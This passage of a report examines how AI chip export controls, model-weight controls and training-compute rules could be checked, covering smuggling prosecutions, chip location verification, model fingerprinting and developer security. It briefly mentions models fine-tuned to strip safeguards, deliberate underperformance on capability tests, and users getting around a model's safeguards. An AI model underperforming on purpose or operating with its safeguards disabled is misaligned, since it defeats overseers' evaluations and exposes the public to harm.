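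Shipping papers help only if the exporter fills them in honestly. Harmonized System group 8473.30 covers computer parts and accessories, so an AI baseboard can share a customs code with ordinary memory modules. American export filings also include an export-control classification, but the exporter chooses it and writes the description of the goods.

An officer who opens the box has several ways to identify what is inside.

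| Check | Who can do it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label and model name | Any officer | Someone may have replaced the label |
| Ask the maker about the part and serial numbers | An officer, with the maker's help | The numbers may belong to another chip |
| Compare the hardware with photographs | An officer with some training | Variants of one design look alike |
| Power the chip on, read its details and measure its speed | A technician with a suitable server | Altered software may report the wrong model |
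| Have the chip sign a message with a secret key from the factory | A technician, with the maker's help | Older chips may not support it |

Chip variants are the closest equivalent to look-alike species in the wildlife trade. Nvidia based the H20 and the H100 on the same silicon design, but until April 2025 it could sell the H20, but not the H100, to China without a licence. An officer who recognised the hardware still needed the part number or a test to tell them apart. Most chips for large data centres don't fit an ordinary computer, so a customs post would have to send them to a laboratory to be powered on and tested.

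These checks are easier than identifying a dried fin, because the maker knows every model it has sold and a working chip can report its own serial number. Inspectors have more difficulty choosing which boxes to open.

### What exposed three smuggling networks

In August 2025, federal agents arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who allegedly ran a California company called ALX Solutions. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the company made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, countries that smugglers often use as stops on the way to China. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the chips included H100s.

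Investigators built this case largely from records. None of the companies that supposedly received the goods had paid ALX. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company. Examining the chips would not have revealed this mismatch. Agents then searched the office and seized phones containing messages about shipping controlled chips through Malaysia. Prosecutors also allege that ALX put a false label on a shipment in December 2024. These claims come from a criminal complaint and are not findings by a court.

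The second case, which prosecutors announced in December 2025, has led to convictions. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

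The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from court documents. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo, which says he deceived it about the customers. The first 60 baseboards left North Carolina in November 2024 and reached Hong Kong through New York and Singapore. In February 2025 he tried to send another load through Atlanta, where agents from BIS, which writes and enforces the chip rules, intercepted it.

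After the seizure in Atlanta, prosecutors say, the group moved to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The group then allegedly declared the chips as "adapters" and exported them to Canada. Investigators eventually traced five shipments to these warehouses.

In May 2025 someone told agents about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent visited two days later, and BIS soon removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them, and an associate offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return. Before paying, the group sent its own inspectors, who opened the relabelled boxes and compared the contents with photographs of Nvidia products. The inspectors were satisfied, so people who knew what to look for could evidently still recognise the chips despite the new labels.

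The third case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, manager Ruei-Tsang Chang, and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they used a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

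Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as reported in Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men deceived it too.

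Super Micro's own compliance staff grew suspicious as the orders increased. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), they held back shipments and began audits, and Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. The company carried out one audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department did its own check that December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants misled inspectors about which servers were present.

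Prosecutors have not said what first exposed the Super Micro scheme. The evidence they describe includes messages, false documents and camera footage. The compliance staff who became suspicious knew how much the customer was buying, so they could ask whether it had room for so many servers. An airport officer looking at one shipment would not know the total and could not ask that question.

In these accounts, the main failure was not that officers inspected AI chips and mistook them for harmless goods. BIS agents stopped the chips at Atlanta, and in New Jersey they recognised the chips once someone had told them where to look. This supports the objection that enforcement depends more on records and informants than on what an inspector can identify. But the public learns only about networks that investigators caught. If an officer examined a relabelled baseboard and let it go, probably nobody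 would charge the exporter.

Suppliers can also stop a sale before there is anything to inspect. In a separate case announced that same month, the Department of Justice alleged that three people sought chips from a California company to ship to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the buyers never passed its checks and got no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

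The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House has yet to approve the bill. Rewards might be cheaper than searching more shipments, because warehouse workers, drivers and salespeople may already know which ones are suspicious. But rewards could also produce many false reports, which officers would have to investigate.

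### How many chips reach China illegally

In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000 chips, which would be worth about $3.2 billion at $23,000 each. That figure is very uncertain because they had to rely on indirect evidence.

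The Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people involved in the trade. It reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

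C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted individual transactions in public records and found three likely routes to Chinese users:

- **Transshipment:** 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- **University purchases:** Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers.
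- **Unclear ownership:** Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has owners who may have ties to China. This does not establish that its chips went there.

The average transshipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. All 50 together were worth less than 3% of what prosecutors say Super Micro's customer diverted in a few weeks.

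That gap largely results from the method. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, and says its figures almost certainly understate the total. Such a count misses chips that a shipper declares as adapters. The software that reads aquarium-fish invoices has the same weakness.

Whether these quantities matter depends on what the buyer wants to do. Lennart Heim, a policy analyst quoted by The Wire China, says schemes like Hsu's are probably too small to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that developers need for the most advanced models. But 7,000 H100s would be more than nine times the total that BIS now lets a data centre offer Chinese companies without a licence. Heim thinks smaller quantities may be going to research institutes and military users. Nvidia disputes that they are going to military users and says China has plenty of domestic chips for military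 use.

### Checks after export

An American official can learn where a chip ended up by visiting the customer. BIS calls this visit an end-use check, and it can happen before a sale or after delivery. The official compares the equipment on site with the export papers and asks who uses it.

BIS has few people for this work. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, covering every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2024 it had around a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and Grunewald and Fist found that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about 13 times the bureau's whole fiscal 2025 budget of about $191 million, only part of which goes to enforcement.

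One importer can also have more chips than an officer could count. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware, which would be roughly 150,000 chips if it cost about $30,000 per chip. An officer would have to check a sample. She should choose serial numbers at random from the sales records and ask to see those chips working, rather than just count boxes.

As with eels, a small random sample is enough to expose a large diversion. If 10% of a customer's chips have gone to China, an officer who picks 29 serial numbers at random has a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. But the customer must not know in advance which chips she will ask for.

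Even if an inspector counts every chip correctly, the customer can move them the following week. Host governments may also limit when and where American officials can visit.

### Chinese customs checks on the same chips

China has also had to find Nvidia chips in cargo. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had sent teams to major ports to examine semiconductor shipments. The teams were initially enforcing official advice that Chinese companies should stop buying the H20 and another chip Nvidia made for China. The checks then widened to other advanced chips, including those smuggled in despite American law. Customs officers had previously done little to stop such chips if the importer paid the duty.

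The Chinese officers faced the same boxes, codes and misleading descriptions as their American counterparts, but their task was easier because a chip that has arrived in Shenzhen is already at its destination. American officers have to find out whether a chip bound for Malaysia will later go somewhere else. China can also directly tell its large technology companies not to buy a product, which may be more effective than inspecting shipments.

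If China kept up these checks, they would help enforce the American controls from the importing side. But the checks depend on Chinese industrial policy and could end if the government wanted more foreign chips.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Inspectors can get evidence of an internet-connected chip's location without a visit, using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

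1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret digital key into the chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. Later, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm which chip signed.
5. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

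The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, then

*distance ≤ v × t / 2.*

Light travels about 300,000 km a second through empty space and about 200,000 km a second through optical fibre. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, the limits are

*empty space: 300,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,500 km;*

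*fibre: 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km.*

A cautious regulator would use the larger figure, because radio and laser links can be faster than fibre. Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore. The island of Hainan, the closest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The same delay would prove very little if the server were in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border. The chip would have to answer within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

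As long as the key stays secret, a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer, because cables take indirect routes and equipment adds delays. A fast answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant country or from a congested network in the next city. Using several servers narrows down the chip's location, because it must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

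The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay spoils the result. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to show whether a chip is in the approved building or a warehouse across the road.

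The method has other limits. A chip cannot respond if it is switched off, broken or disconnected, and inspectors cannot tell from the missing response which of these has happened. If someone extracted the chip's secret key, another machine could respond in its place. Inspectors also cannot tell from a chip's location who is renting it.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the objections to it

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and communication delays to assess whether they are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track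 GPU Locations* (2026).

A program on each server collects the data and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the results to show BIS which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit.

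The software works with three generations of chips, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only for the two newest. The H100 and H200 belong to the oldest, so this stronger check does not cover most of the models named in the smuggling cases. Smugglers and their customers also have no reason to install the software. But it can let honest companies account for their chips, so that investigators can concentrate on the rest.

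In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nothing was in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. Nvidia's announcement later that month makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for rough location checks on newer chips.

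A stronger objection concerns security. According to The Decoder, Nvidia has rejected proposals for a "kill switch" that would disable a chip remotely, arguing that hackers or hostile governments could misuse it. A location check does not need a kill switch, but it does need a way for an outside server to query the chip, and buyers may suspect that this access could be used for more than checking location.

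China's internet regulator raised that doubt in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Honest customers elsewhere may also dislike sending data about their equipment to a supplier in another country. An open-source program, such as the one Nvidia uses, lets them see what data it collects, but not what happens to the data afterwards.

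### Registers of serial numbers

A simpler approach is a register that lists each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Owners would report every sale or move, and an officer could compare the entries with the chips on site.

Registers of wild animals are weakest at the first entry. This is less of a problem for chips, because the maker can register each one at the factory before any buyer is involved. Makers and server companies also have sales records for many chips already in use, which would give a new register a starting point that governments lack for old ivory.

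| | Register | Location check |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Reports of sales and moves, plus visits | A working chip, an internet connection and trusted servers nearby |
| Chips that are switched off | Included | No answer |
| Older models | Included if they have a serial number | Less reliable without a secret key |
| Main source of misses | Owners who report falsely between visits | Stolen keys and moves within about 20 miles |
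| Main source of false alarms | Late paperwork, repairs and replaced parts | Slow networks, faults and disconnected chips |

Location checks and a register of chips work best together. An unanswered location check is useful only if the register records which chip should have responded and who was responsible for it. The register is only as current as the chip owners' reports unless location checks test it between inspections.

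Fleet Intelligence is partly a register, because it gathers the identities and reported locations of many chips in one place. But Nvidia keeps it, and it covers only Nvidia's chips on servers that run the software. A government register would have to include other makers and follow chips that change hands, including those moved between servers. It would also hold commercially sensitive information about how much computing power each company owns.

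### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of this. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, hardware or a physical measure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which also includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department could therefore choose visits and a stock list instead of location queries, so the bill does not require tracking, although news reports often call it a tracking bill. According to ZDNet Korea, the text did not require a remote shut-off either, and it let the department waive some rules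 that would harm American competitiveness.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that periodic visits need not be unannounced, so a customer could prepare for them. Her point about inspection is sound however the bill is read, and the department could address it by ordering visits at random. She also thinks the department's deadline for imposing the requirement, a year after the bill becomes law, is too long.

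The Chip Security Act could now pass Congress as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final text. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that his was the last approval negotiators needed (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

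Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the chip provisions have a good chance. Eastland's sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes to them. She describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the choice between the two in the March text seems to have survived. If so, the Commerce Department will decide whether chips must respond to location queries or officials will mostly check inventory lists.

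## Model weights as an export-controlled good

When smugglers divert a chip, it is missing from someone's inventory, and an inspector who checks serial numbers may notice. A model's weights are numbers stored in ordinary computer files, and a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place. An official could visit the developer every week, find every file in place, and not learn that someone else has a copy.

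### Why border checks miss model files

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The files take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive the size of a matchbox. Over an internet connection that carries a gigabit per second, sending them takes

*8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds,*

or a little over two hours. A terabyte is about as much data as 300 hours of high-definition film, so the transfer would not stand out at a company that moves such amounts every day.

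The sender can also encrypt the files, which makes them look like random data. Neither a customs officer with the drive nor a network operator carrying the traffic could then distinguish them from an encrypted backup of someone's videos. CITES dealt with look-alike sharks by requiring permits for the whole family, but a government could hardly require a permit for every large encrypted file that crosses a border.

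### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, BIS issued the first American export control on model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The agency acknowledged that a thief could copy weights and instantly send them anywhere in the world, and that further spread would then be hard to prevent. It concluded that officials should examine transfers before they happened.

The rule required a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one with unpublished weights) to any country if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations to train it. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet, because the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

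Companies based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries could send weights to most destinations without a licence if the recipient took specified security measures. BIS would normally refuse a licence for most other transfers.

The rule had three main exemptions:

- **Published weights.** American export rules generally don't cover published technology, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of none above 10²⁶ operations.
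- **Models built on published weights.** A company could train a published model further, up to a limit. BIS's preamble sets this at 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference amount of training, whichever is higher, while ArentFox Schiff give the first figure as 2.5 × 10²⁵.
- **Closed models weaker than the best published one.** BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal these.

The third exemption would have narrowed the rule considerably. In July 2026 government evaluators judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, comparable overall to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. On that estimate, the rule would have covered only closed models from about the last six months. Exporters also had to compare benchmark scores or ask BIS to find out whether their models were exempt.

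BIS moved part of the check to cloud providers. When a customer rents computers to train a model, the provider hands over the finished weights, and this is one of the few times someone other than the developer can know that weights are about to move. BIS told providers to be suspicious if the customer belonged to a company from outside the partner countries, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

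Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites harm to innovation, the burden on companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries, but doesn't mention the difficulty of checking weights. The department formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in its rule on remote access to chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, according to the new rule, the government never enforced the earlier one. There is therefore no record of how well a licence requirement for weights works in practice.

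BIS had promised a replacement, but National Law Review's list of the main changes in the November rule includes no new control on weights.

### The letters to Anthropic

The government had meanwhile restricted two models without a general rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that officials reportedly acted after an American company warned them that users could get around the safeguards and use the models' full ability to find and exploit software flaws.

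The letter's requirement depended on each user's nationality, which Anthropic had no quick way to check. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. A second letter on 26 June lifted the requirement on Mythos for certain trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

The department named the models, so it did not have to set a threshold. It could also stop access quickly because Anthropic held the weights and ran the service. A letter to Anthropic would not have affected a copy already taken abroad. Mondaq calls the legal basis novel, since the department had not previously treated access to a model as an export.

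### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had tried to control software exports before. For decades, mainly armies and diplomats used encryption, and the State Department listed it as a munition. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary internet users wanted it too, but American companies needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad.

The government wanted to know whether its intelligence agencies could still read messages that foreigners encrypted with American products. It could not put that in a public rule without revealing what the agencies could do, so it used key length as a proxy threshold. A key is the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992 companies could export some products with 40-bit keys after a quick review. The difference between a 40-bit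 key and a 128-bit key is enormous:

*2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²;*

*2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸.*

Key length was easy to state and check, because a reviewer could read it in the documentation and confirm it in the code. Companies designed products to fit the export limit, as Nvidia later did with chips. Netscape offered its browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad.

Faster computers soon made the limit outdated. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

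The rules also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that contained printed source code (the human-readable text of a program). The department said the book could go abroad freely but a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, used this difference to export its source code as printed books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. Prosecutors had investigated PGP's author, Phil Zimmermann, after earlier versions spread abroad over the internet, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

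Karn sued over the disk and lost in a federal district court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. A district judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel found that the licensing system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the dispute over the export rules back to a lower court, and no court ever struck down the controls in a final judgment.

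The US government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which began to allow products with 56-bit keys, at first only from companies that promised to build in a means for the authorities to recover the keys. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. People who published source code freely online only had to notify the government.

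This happened partly because officials could not stop free programs from spreading, so the controls did little to keep strong encryption from a foreigner determined to get it. But officials could make Netscape and Microsoft obey. This put American companies at a disadvantage, because they had to sell weak products abroad while foreign competitors sold strong ones. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. That year more than half the members of the House of Representatives co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

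Commerce was therefore probably the main reason for the change, and the availability of strong encryption elsewhere made the lost sales harder to justify. The free-speech cases added a risk that the courts would force the government to loosen the controls, and they help explain why the 2000 rule was so lenient towards published source code. Still, the controls had kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for most of a decade, which some officials would count as a success.

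A good programmer with a textbook can write an encryption program, but BIS argued that nobody can reproduce the weights of an advanced model without thousands of advanced chips. A control on weights could therefore keep more from foreign buyers than a control on encryption could, as long as nobody leaked the files and no comparable model was available elsewhere. Published Chinese models now make the second condition harder to meet, as foreign encryption products did in the 1990s. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights, because people don't read them as they read source code. BIS largely avoided that question by exempting published weights.

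### Identifying an exact copy

Suppose an investigator has seized a drive and can read the files. If they are an exact copy of a controlled model, she can establish this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the common version SHA-256. The same file always gives the same number, and the chance that a different file gives it by accident is

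*1 / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷.*

The developer can give the regulator the hash without handing over the weights, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. Checking a file against the hash takes almost no computing and almost never produces a false alarm.

But comparing hashes misses every altered copy. If someone changes a single weight or saves the model in another file format, the hash changes completely even though the model behaves as before. An inspector can therefore use a hash to confirm that a file is a controlled model, but not to rule it out.

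### Recognising a modified copy

People have ordinary reasons to fine-tune models (train them further on new data), merge several into one, or compress them by storing each weight less precisely. They also distil models, which means training a new model on an old one's answers. Researchers have developed fingerprints to recognise related models after such changes, some based on the weights and others on the model's answers.

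Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compare weights. A language model consists of many layers, each with several tables of numbers. For each table the researchers calculate

*t = √(sum of the squares of all its numbers).*

This gives one value per layer for each type of table. The method then measures how closely two models' values rise and fall together across layers. The calculation takes little computing power and needs no test questions, but the investigator must have both sets of weights in readable form.

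The evaluation covered more than 110 pairs of published models. Some pairs had independent origins, some came from the same series but differed in size, and the rest shared a base model but differed in their further training. The method perfectly separated the pairs that shared a base from those that only belonged to the same series. Three earlier methods also gave high scores to pairs with a shared base but could not reliably tell models of the same series from unrelated ones. Perfect separation in a sample of this size is still compatible with an error rate of a few per cent.

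An investigator who can only send questions to a model needs the other kind of fingerprint. In *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), the fingerprint is a set of multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently and confidently gets wrong, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. If the suspect model makes the same unusual mistakes, it is probably related. A teacher might detect copying in an exam the same way, since sharing a rare wrong answer is more suspicious than sharing a right one.

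One illustration compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a fine-tuned version of itself and with an unrelated model. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the fine-tuned version's answer matched the original's 32 times and the unrelated model's matched 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the fine-tuned version's answer matched 39 times and the unrelated model's 10 times.

| Test by Zhang and colleagues | Pairs | Related models detected | False alarms |
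|---|---|---|---|
| 56 published models, with various changes to their weights | 770 | 87.8% | 1% |
| 91 deployments, with different settings for running the models | 1,260 | 93.5% | 1% |

As with DNA orders, most flags would be wrong in a wide search. If a regulator screened 10,000 models online, of which 20 descended from a controlled model, then at the rates in the first row it would find about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 100 others. If it compared each model with 20 controlled ones and the errors were independent, about 18% of unrelated models would be wrongly flagged at least once.

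Both kinds of fingerprint become less reliable the more a model is changed by heavy retraining or merging. A distilled model has its own weights, so comparing weights may find nothing, although its answers may still resemble the original's in some ways. Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues assume that the suspect's operator has not adapted the model or its interface to defeat the test, but a smuggler would have a strong reason to do so. The reported rates are therefore more relevant to careless copying than to determined theft.

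Developers can also plant a hidden mark in a model. Like a microchip in a python, the mark helps only if the developer added it before anyone took the model.

### Three questions a rule might ask

A rule on weights can depend on a model's identity, its ancestry or its abilities, and the American measures have used all three. The letters to Anthropic identified models by name. The 2025 rule depended on ancestry because it kept certain foreign-made models under control after fine-tuning or compression. It also exempted weaker closed models, which required comparing models' abilities.

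| Question | Test | What it can settle today |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the named model? | Hash | Yes for an exact copy, but a different hash proves nothing |
| Does it descend from the named model? | Fingerprint of weights or answers | Often, if nobody has tried to hide it |
| Is it as capable as the named model? | Benchmarks and expert testing | Roughly, given time and the ability to run the model |

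These questions can have different answers for the same file. A heavily compressed copy of a model may be much less capable than the original, while a model that another company trained independently may be just as capable. A copy can also be more dangerous than its original. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of published language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

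Capability is closest to what the government cares about, but testing it is slow. A good score shows that a model can do a task, but a poor score may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or that someone has deliberately made it underperform. Training compute, the 2025 rule's main threshold, is also hard to determine from a file, because it depends on how much data the developer used as well as on the number of weights, and an investigator can count only the weights.

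All these tests also need a suspect file or a service to query. They can help in a lawsuit or criminal case after someone has found a copy, but they don't help an officer find one.

### Regulating the developer's security

A government can instead regulate how developers guard their weights. The 2025 rule did this in part by limiting its main exemption to cases where the recipient took security measures. Inspectors can then visit a building and examine its computer network instead of looking for a file that could be anywhere. In 2024, the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for such rules, ranging from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable states.

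Some of these measures are easy to check. An auditor can count the people with access to the weights, confirm that no single employee can copy them alone, and hire specialists to attempt a theft. She can also measure how fast data can leave the servers. The words a model writes take up little space, whereas its weights are huge. Suppose a server can send out only 10,000 bytes a second, enough for more than 1,000 words. Copying a terabyte of weights through that connection would take

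*10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁸ seconds,*

or about three years. A thief who controlled 100 such servers could do it in 12 days, so the developer would need to limit their combined output or notice the theft quickly. The limit also does nothing against an employee who walks out with a drive.

Security rules are limited, like the screening of DNA orders, because they depend on suppliers within the government's reach. They cannot protect weights that a developer chooses to publish. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which users download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Stolen weights cannot be recalled either, so a security inspection has to find security flaws before anyone takes a copy.

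## Checking rules on AI training runs

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and several weeks, so it is harder to hide than copying a model's weights, which thieves can do in hours. Whether some laws apply to a model depends on how much computing its developer used to train it. Inspectors can't measure that total afterwards, because chips look the same after a training run as before, and the finished weights don't show how much data went into them. Inspectors have to check the developer's records or take measurements while the chips are working.

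### Why laws count operations

Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, but a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide ceiling on training runs. They accept that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk, but prefer it because tests for dangerous abilities can't rule out dangers that nobody thought to test for. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds the practical reasons that large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power and that governments can restrict access to the chips.

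| Law | Applies above | Main duties | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the EU's AI Office, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission, through the AI Office |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish information about new models; large developers also publish a safety framework; report critical incidents to the state | The state attorney general |
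| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with a new office to oversee developers |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In the EU, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer can contest this by showing that the model's abilities don't justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information,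 test a model, order its recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers let officials ask developers how much computing they used, but officials still depend on the developers' answers. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

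### One training run, counted in two ways

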